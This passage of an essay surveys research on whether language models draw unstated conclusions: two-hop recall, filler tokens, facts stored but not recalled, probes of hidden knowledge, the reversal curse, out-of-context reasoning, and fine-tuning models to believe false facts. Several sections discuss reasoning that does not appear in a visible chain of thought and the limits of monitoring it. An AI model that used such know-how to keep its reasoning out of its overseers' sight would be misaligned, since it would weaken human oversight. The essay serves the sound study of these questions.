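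A sequence of two lookups may still be too simple a description of large models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tracked the layer at which each entity in a chain becomes readable inside a model. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, though at a different position in the question. If the model always found each link before the next, the bridge entity would be readable in the earlier layer. The model does not necessarily use the activity that researchers can read, so this result does not refute the explanation from small networks, but large models may reach some answers by several routes at once.

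Longer chains are also harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

### Newer models on natural facts

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models from 2024, and later models are much better at combining facts from their ordinary training. A January 2026 test included questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts discuss inventors' ages alongside atomic numbers, so a model could seldom answer by recalling a text that linked the two. A model that always gave the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent.

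Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right. GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 9.7 and 3.9 percent right. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4, which got 31 percent of the two-step questions right, did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Missing knowledge does not explain the errors, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the combined ones when it could write out its reasoning. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly without a chain of thought. Llama 3 8B also succeeded when the facts were in its prompt. Models combine facts in the prompt much more easily than facts they must first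 retrieve from their weights.

Retrieving two facts independently is easier than using one to find the next. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as a composer's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, in 85.7 percent of cases. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its score fell to 7.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89 to 36 percent. The network has to produce the sum and immediately use it to look up another fact, as it does with Hay.

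### Why meaningless text improves the answers

Gemini's scores of 60 and 34 percent came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without the list, it scored 46 and 18 percent. Adding the list also raised Opus 4's two-step score from 17 to 31 percent. Such additions are called filler tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit. They contain no information about the question, and repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

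A likely explanation is that filler lets the network do more computation. A model processes every token through all its layers, and later tokens can use results from earlier ones. Three hundred extra tokens therefore provide 300 extra places to look up a fact or hold a partial result. But they do not add layers, so they help more with work the network can do in parallel than with long chains in which each step depends on the previous one.

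*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested filler on 13 models, using arithmetic and code problems instead of chained facts. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the model, the task and the filler. A list of animals could help where a list of Fibonacci numbers barely did. In one model, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could recover the answer from the filler positions more accurately when the filler improved performance. This suggests that information about the answer was accumulating there.

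Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, though. In one multiplication experiment, the gain remained after Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading the question, so the network could not have processed the problem there. Inserting text also changes the position of the answer and how the network's attention is distributed, so it is uncertain how much of Gemini's improvement on chained facts came from additional lookups.

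Gemini's figures may also be too high because the model may have reasoned undetected on some questions. Google gives users no way to switch off the model's reasoning, so the tester began the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But the service that relayed the answers might have failed to pass on some reasoning. The tester put the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly under 10 percent. Hidden reasoning is less likely because answers were limited to 20 tokens, and because it should also have helped with four-step questions, where Gemini stayed near chance.

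### GPT-6 Astra and looped networks

By September 2026, the limit had moved again. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer them immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 answers from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

Four of the questions form a useful series because they have the same answer. It is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, the one a certain airport is named after. The questions start at different points in this chain of facts.

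| How the question identifies the airport | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, but the river is the longest one flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but the city is Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, even though the final steps stayed the same. Subramani puts its limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal, with few questions and only 20 or 50 attempts at each, so the difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be chance. Astra may also have skipped some steps through direct associations, such as one between Ulm and the Danube. But the difference between the models is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain.

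Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a variant of the network behind almost all current language models. Raschka, who has written an explainer on the technique, treats this as rumour. Subramani thinks looping is a plausible cause of the improvement, because it would give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. It would also let the model pass back much more information than a single written word can hold. He finds OpenAI's explanation, that Astra is simply more intelligent, inadequate without a mechanism.

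The looped networks of Zhang and colleagues show that such a mechanism can work, but they had only a few layers and ran the loop once. To show that looping accounts for Astra's results, researchers would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that has no loop. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow how models reason.

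### How much the question supplies

All of these tests prompt the model for the conclusion. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" gives the starting point and both relations, in the order the model has to use them, and leaves out only Hay. That puts it at cue level 3 or higher, and a model could answer every such question correctly without volunteering a conclusion.

As in GIANTS, whoever writes the question has already chosen which facts to combine. In the artificial world of Zhang and colleagues, each entity has 20 facts, and each fact leads to an entity with 20 more. That makes 400 two-step conclusions about each entity and 800,000 in all, and each test question is about only one of them.

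To test whether a model volunteers the inference, a researcher would have to leave the second relation out of the prompt. The researcher could fine-tune a model on the separate facts about Russ and Hay, ask it for a short biography of Russ, and count how often it wrote that he had married someone from Showing. To allow for guessing, the researcher would also count how often it named some other invented city. None of these experiments included such a prompt. If the model left out the city, that would again prove little, but a correct mention would mean that it had connected the facts without a question that pointed to the connection.

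Even a correct immediate answer doesn't show when the model made the inference. Gemini may have combined Tesla's age with the periodic table when the question arrived, or it may have learned a direct link between Tesla and radon in training. The benefit from filler favours the first explanation, because the model hardly needed help with single facts it had stored. The number of possible combinations also favours it, since a network that stored every two-step conclusion in the artificial world would need 20 times as many entries as there are facts. For most two-step answers, the best-supported explanation is that the model derives them when asked, without writing down the steps.

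Chance-level answers about Russ's spouse show that the model could not produce "Showing" in response to that question. But a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked in the wrong direction. In the reversal curse, for example, a model trained on "A is B" cannot say what B is. A conclusion formed in training could in principle be inaccessible in the same way.

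## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall on request

A model that cannot answer "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis) may never have learned the fact, or it may have the fact stored in its weights but be unable to recall it from this question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compares the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. An ordinary test score counts both as the same error. The difference matters for unstated conclusions because the usual way to find out whether a model holds one is to ask directly, and a direct question would miss a conclusion that the model has stored but cannot recall.

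### Encoding and knowing

To tell the cases apart, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they recreate the conditions in which it learned the fact. For example, the model receives the opening of the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before the bassist's name, and has to continue it. A second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. The model has to answer without a chain of thought, which makes it harder to infer the name from other facts.

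In the test of knowing, the model answers four short questions without access to the article. Two ask for the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. The other two reverse this and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

The model answers every question eight times. If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers to question *q*, leaving out answers too vague to grade, the definitions are:

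- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four of the short questions.

The researchers asked the models the short questions with and without "thinking", their term for a written chain of thought and for the similar reasoning that newer models produce by default. The combinations give five profiles. The last three columns show how the facts divided among these profiles in three of the 13 models.

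| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
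| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of these encoded facts that they could not recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, such facts made up 25.8 percent of the benchmark, and thinking recovered about 58 percent of them, or 14.9 percentage points.

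Larger models improved more at storing facts than at recalling them. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the smallest model to 23 percent in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. The smallest model had fewer recall failures because it had stored few facts to recall.

These figures depend on definitions that are deliberately stricter for knowing a fact than for encoding it. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one try out of two, but as known only if it succeeds in four out of four. A model that always names the bassist correctly but cannot name the band when asked about Paterson is therefore counted as failing to recall the fact. This was the most common kind of failure in the larger models, where 40 to 50 percent of the facts a model did not know were ones it missed only when the question was reversed. So "cannot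 recall" often means that the model cannot recall the fact in one direction. The result does not depend on the cut-off of 0.5, because the leading models still encoded nearly everything when Calderon and colleagues raised it to 0.99.

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The premises of a discovery like Swanson's tend to appear in specialist papers with far fewer readers than most encyclopedia articles, so a model might well have stored them but have trouble recalling them.

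### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Writing out the steps helps a model get from a song to its singer to his wife, since each step leads to the next. Recalling where Oasis first played takes only a single fact, with no steps to write out. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps even with single facts. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the fact it has stored.

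Luck does not fit the results for models trained to think, because thinking made their answers more consistent, with a larger share of the eight correct. Inference also fits poorly, because thinking recovered less than 20 percent of the facts those models had not encoded, against 40 to 65 percent of those they had. Calderon and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule inference out, since a model that lacks one fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts from which it could have inferred it. They favour the third explanation mainly because facts like these need no deduction. Luck may explain much of the gain in the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, because asking them to reason step by step made their answers less consistent.

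In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning helps models recall facts. They used models that let the user switch reasoning on or off, and ran their most detailed experiments on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on 1,000 simpler questions about books, companies, record labels and marriages. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

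When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with filler of the same length, but not with a single "Let me think." The likely reason is extra computation, as with the number lists that helped Gemini 3 Pro on chained facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

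The content of the reasoning accounts for the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

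In their example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered Birendra without reasoning when it was given only the other kings on the list, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. This involves more than recall, because a model given nine kings only has to continue the series. But a list of kings is also the kind of passage in which a model would have seen Birendra's name during training. The encoding test in WikiProfile gives the model such a passage, and a model that reasons may be writing one for itself.

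The method is risky because the model can also prime itself with errors. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of the chains of thought that contained only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of those with at least one false fact. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

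A model that writes several paragraphs before it proposes magnesium for migraine may therefore be using them to recall a published idea. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, though their sample had too few complex questions to settle the matter.

### Hidden knowledge as a matter of ranking

So far the evidence for a stored fact has been that the model produces it under some condition. An earlier study looked for facts that a model's internal activity reflects better than its output does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of knowledge as ranking. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and let some method score them all. The degree of knowledge, *K*, is

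*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external scoring method can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while an internal method can also use the activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

A question about the Volvo B58 shows how the counting works. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The scores below come from Gemma 2 9B. The first column of scores is the probability that the model would write the answer. The second measures how strongly the model leaned towards calling each answer correct when shown it. The third comes from a linear probe trained on the model's internal activity.

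| Candidate answer | Correct? | Writing it | Judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

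Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so *K* is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its *K* is 1. Perfect ranking is a fairly lenient standard, since the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8 percent chance of being correct but scored the wrong answers even lower.

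Gekhman and colleagues applied this to about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and added the correct answer from their dataset if the model had not produced it. The average *K* was 40 percent higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50) with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, largely because Llama was better at judging answers it was given than at producing them.

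For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter count, which included only questions where no other version of the right answer had appeared and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32 percent if the missing correct answers had been among the candidates.

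All three models were small and open, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the method requires access to a network's internal activity and a great deal of computation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is in leading models.

### Could the probe be supplying the knowledge?

Because a probe learns from examples, it could pick up facts in training that the model does not hold. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They trained the probe on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test. For marriages, they also dropped any training question about a person who was the answer to a test question, because the probe could otherwise have learned the marriage from one spouse's question and used it to answer the other's. A linear classifier trained this way could not have learned from its examples who makes the Volvo B58. They also trained it mainly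 on right and wrong answers to questions that the model could answer, so that it would learn to compare answers rather than just identify easy questions.

A probe could still pick up general signs of a good answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write out conclusions from a set of premises. Ten visible features of the text, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted without a probe. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer clues of that kind, but Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with the model's own probabilities.

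*LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average score its probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave every plausible name a high score would do well on that measure. The pairwise ranking in *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because it requires wrong answers to score lower than correct ones.

Villuri and colleagues also found a case that at first looks like a model reaching a conclusion without stating it. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and one change made each of the others invalid. The model answered yes every time, but a probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96 percent of the time.

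Most of that information was already in the model's output. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the gap was larger when the conclusion was valid, and the size of the gap alone ranked the conclusions correctly 89 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the cut-off between yes and no, the model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it shrank to 0.008 in a model with 8 billion weights.

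This finding does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because a general lean towards yes raises all the scores without changing their order, and *K* depends only on the order. The 40 percent gap corresponds to the small advantage that Villuri and colleagues still found after accounting for the lean. It is unclear why the gap is so much larger for facts than for logic. The logic puzzles were artificial, and each prompt contained the premises and the candidate conclusion, so the model had nothing to retrieve.

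Two of their further checks matter for any attempt to detect unstated inferences with a probe. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still ranked 82 percent of the pairs correctly, so much of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises. Probes do not find an answer in every case, though. When the model had to track a route through a grid and the route was too long for it, the probe was right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

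Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only from inside the model may be an ordinary encoded fact that a better prompt would bring out. *Inside-Out* does not rule this out, because it used one wording for each question and told the models to return only the answer, which gave them no opportunity to reason first. Its definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study tried only three. Some of the 9 percent might emerge if the models could first write about the topic. Finding out how many would require asking the same models the same questions with reasoning allowed. Until then, it is safest to say only that the models fail to give those answers when asked in this particular way.

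### The reversal curse and latent learning

The Boardwalk question is hard partly because of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. A text about Oasis is likely to name the band before the club, but the question starts from the club. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 percent when the question reversed it.

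The difference disappeared when the models could choose from four options, and reverse questions were then easier for nine of the 13. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails. But when Oasis is one of the options, the model can use the fact in the direction in which it learned it, by checking whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and do the same for the other three bands. It therefore needs no stored link from the club to the band. Thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2, and it could work in the same way if the model proposes some Manchester bands and tests each one.

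In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) see the reversal curse as one instance of a more general weakness. They argue that neural networks mostly fail at latent learning, which means learning something that is of no use at the time but can be used later. The term comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but went straight to the food when they were put back hungry. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand, and that a network uses it later only if the new task cues it, explicitly or by association.

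Suppose a model has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". It has stored the fact, since it can say whom Plato taught, and it can reverse the fact, since it can say who taught Aristotle when the sentence is in the prompt. On this account, it will still generally fail to say who taught Aristotle when the sentence is not in the prompt, because nothing in training required it to store the fact in a form that starts from Aristotle.

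To test this, they trained small networks from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 entities and 20 kinds of relation, each with an opposite, such as "contains" and "is a subset of". The training data stated 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in reverse as well. They then tested the networks on the 200 missing reversals. The networks got almost none of them right, although they could recall those 200 facts in the direction they had seen and could reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

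The researchers then gave the network a form of retrieval, in which a program put the relevant training document and a few unrelated ones into the prompt before each question. The network now answered the missing reversals well. Unrelated documents alone did not help, and neither did more training data in each step. One training example in eight had contained a fact together with its reversal, which gave the network practice in using information in the prompt. Without those examples, retrieval brought accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12 percent.

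This was "oracle" retrieval, meaning that the researchers already knew which document was relevant and made sure it was included. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the problem of finding it. An ordinary search for "Aristotle" might be enough for a reversal, but finding the right document is most of the work in a discovery like Swanson's.

Their account allows for exceptions. In a richer artificial dataset, where similar entities had similar properties, a network without retrieval reversed facts fairly well because it could guess from those similarities. Large models have learned many more associations, and their training data often includes the same fact in both directions, which is probably why GPT-5 gets most reverse questions right. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge experiments in which models combined facts from separate training documents, although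 they suspect that associations explain some of those results too.

If they are broadly right, a model will seldom volunteer a connection between two things it has read. It would not use the fact about magnesium while writing about migraine unless something in the task prompted it to recall that fact. This would result from how the model stores facts, not from the kind of concealment researchers create when they deliberately hide an ability in a model.

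### When the question fails

The models in these experiments mostly had to produce facts that somebody had already written down. The only exceptions were the logic puzzles and the reversals, and reversing "Plato taught Aristotle" is about the smallest inference possible. A model that eventually names the maker of the Volvo B58 is recalling a fact rather than inferring one. These studies therefore don't directly support the idea that models hold unstated inferences, but they do weaken the other half of Tabarrok's quip, that we only have to ask.

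Recall failures also compound when a conclusion rests on more than one fact. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 72 percent of the WikiProfile facts. If the failures were independent, it would recall both facts in a pair only about 52 percent of the time, before it had tried to combine them. With thinking, it recalled about 88 percent, which gives 77 percent for a pair. So when a model does not connect magnesium with migraine, the tester cannot yet conclude that it has the premises and fails to draw the conclusion. The tester would first have to check each premise separately, using a passage like the one in which the model learned it and then a plain question with thinking allowed.

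## Conclusions implied by training documents but stated in none of them

In some experiments, a model drew a conclusion from facts in separate training documents, none of which were in its prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge these experiments as possible exceptions to their account of latent learning. Some researchers train a model on thousands of documents that together imply a conclusion and then ask for it. Others teach the model a false fact and look for its effects in answers about something else.

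### City 50337

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, wanted to know whether a developer could keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting it from the training data, if hints remained scattered across other documents. They used the identity of a city as a harmless substitute for the dangerous fact. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about it, such as its distance from Sydney (16,900 kilometres). They then asked the model, "What is City 50337?"

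A single distance can't identify the city, because the points 16,900 kilometres from Sydney form a circle on the globe. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually rules one of them out. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a nearby city would have made the answer too obvious. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. The model saw 5,045 distances and compass directions for each of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

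Across ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time without a chain of thought. When the researchers asked which food people eat there, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, the model gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent. To do this, it had to connect the code name to a country and the country to its food. For most tests, the researchers used as a baseline how often the model gave the same answer when the question contained a different code name, so a model that answered "Paris" to everything would not have beaten the baseline.

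They ran four other tasks on the same plan.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between an unnamed city and a known one | Which city it is | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a coin with a code name | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities from 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models revealed whether the coin's bias was 70% or 80% |
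| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The formula | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple formulas but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both formulas | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

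The coin task shows that training could combine evidence from many examples. Telling a 70 percent bias from an 80 percent one with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each flip was a separate example.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. The researchers left GPT-4 out of the functions task because of the cost. Both models were unreliable, and small changes to a prompt could change the result. GPT-3.5 also struggled to combine two inferences. When one unnamed function had to work on the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent, although it had been trained on such combinations of other functions. Fine-tuned models show a similar weakness when they fail to combine two invented facts. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. OpenAI has long since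 replaced both models, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the experiment is still relevant to when a model reaches a conclusion.

### Before the question or after it

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 might have stored the separate distances and worked out the city only when asked, or it might already have learned the city's identity during fine-tuning. To find out, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning and asked the same questions. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and did hardly better with 200 examples than with ten. If it could not identify the city with the distances in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have done so by silently recalling them. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably learned the city's identity during fine-tuning.

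None of the experiments on two-step recall produced such direct evidence that a conclusion existed before anyone asked for it. The argument still has gaps, because 200 examples are far fewer than 5,045 and the comparison relies on GPT-3.5 being bad at using a long prompt. GPT-4 was better at this in early trials, and a current model allowed to reason could probably calculate the location, so the same comparison would be weaker evidence about a newer model.

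A network can predict thousands of distances better if it places City 50337 in northern France, so training favors that conclusion. Linking Russ to Showing, where Russ's spouse was born, doesn't help a network predict either the sentence about the marriage or the one about the birthplace. The magnesium hypothesis is more like the Russ example, since a model can predict a paper on magnesium and a paper on migraine well without it.

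### A single direction added to the activity

A year later, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what such training changes inside a model. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, or a vector. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to that list pushes the model's activity in one direction, for example towards caution. They found that fine-tuning on these tasks often amounts to little more than adding one steering vector.

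They worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B and a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If *x* is the input to the add-on, its output is *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are tables of trained numbers. The output can point in a different direction for every input, and an add-on of the size they used could spread over as many as 64 independent directions. They trained one on a single layer, then compared its output at 20 points in a training example and 20 points in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the outputs lay along the same line. In symbols,

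*BAx* ≈ *c*(*x*)*v*

where *v* is a fixed direction and only the multiplier *c*(*x*) depends on the text.

Wang and colleagues then extracted *v* and added it to the original model's activity. On the functions task, the original model could then answer questions about what the fine-tuned model had learned, though less reliably than with the full add-on. They also trained a steering vector from scratch and, for cities and functions, added it only where the code name appeared. The trained vector did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

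Their explanation, which they call a fuzzy hypothesis, is that the model already represents Tokyo and can already use that representation to answer questions about food or countries. Training finds a vector that makes the code name act like Tokyo, so the model can answer the same questions about the code name using mechanisms it already has.

The account works well for a related task, in which a model learns to choose the safer option in made-up scenarios and can later report that it is cautious. Like some other later works, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups such self-descriptions with the city result, treating both as cases of inferring a common pattern from many observations. When Wang and colleagues translated the vector for caution into the words it most promoted, they found "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages, along with "clarinet". The vectors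 for cities and functions did not translate into anything readable.

A simple version of the hypothesis predicts that the trained vector turns "City 12345" into London by adding the activity for "London" minus the activity for the code name. Adding this difference worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from it, and from one another when the researchers repeated the training. Many different vectors seem able to produce the same behaviour. When the researchers trained an add-on for every layer at once, Gemma almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely. Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 learned about City 50337 in the same way.

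An experiment with even less training supports the idea that most of the machinery exists before the added training. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new, meaningless words to two small models and trained only the vectors for those words. In one task, the models learned that the first word was smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on. They then had to compare words further apart. Training on only these minimal facts gave inconclusive results. When the training also included contrasting examples, average accuracy across all tasks rose to 65 percent in Llama 3 8B and 60 percent in Mistral 7B, against a baseline of 49 percent.

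The models were more accurate when the two words were further apart in the order. One would expect the opposite if they had chained the comparisons together, since proving that the first word is smaller than the tenth takes more steps than proving that it is smaller than the third. The pattern would make sense if training had spread the words out roughly like numbers on a line, because distant positions are easier to tell apart. Shaki and colleagues found that the learned vectors encoded size in a way that resembled numbers.

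### Whether this is an inference

One could object that the training procedure identified the city and the model only stores the result. When a program fits a line to points on a graph, few people would say the line made an inference. On this view, fine-tuning adjusts the vector for City 50337 until the predicted distances fit, and no step involves reasoning that only Paris lies at all those distances.

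"City 50337 is Paris" is still a reasonable candidate for a conclusion that a model formed but didn't state. Like the conclusion of an inference, it depends on evidence from many documents, and the model can use it to answer questions about food that look nothing like the training examples. Training seems to have combined the distances, and the model then connected the city to its food when someone asked. However, the internal evidence comes from Gemma, and the evidence from GPT-3.5 is indirect.

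If the fixed-direction account is right, this kind of inference also has a narrow range, because it only attaches a new name to something the model already represents. A model trained on separate documents about fish oil and Raynaud's disease would have no existing representation of the treatment to attach a name to. The functions task suggests that the limit is not quite so strict, because GPT-3.5 could learn formulas with large constants, such as *x* + 883, which must rarely have appeared in its earlier training data, although addition and three-digit numbers certainly had.

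### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

In the experiments with false facts, the training documents state the main claim outright but may leave its consequences unstated. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, including that bakers set their ovens to 450°F (232°C) for cakes instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). If that were true, ovens would wear out sooner and bakery staff would need more protection from burns. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would include such consequences in its answers or only repeat the temperature. They say a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like its ordinary knowledge.

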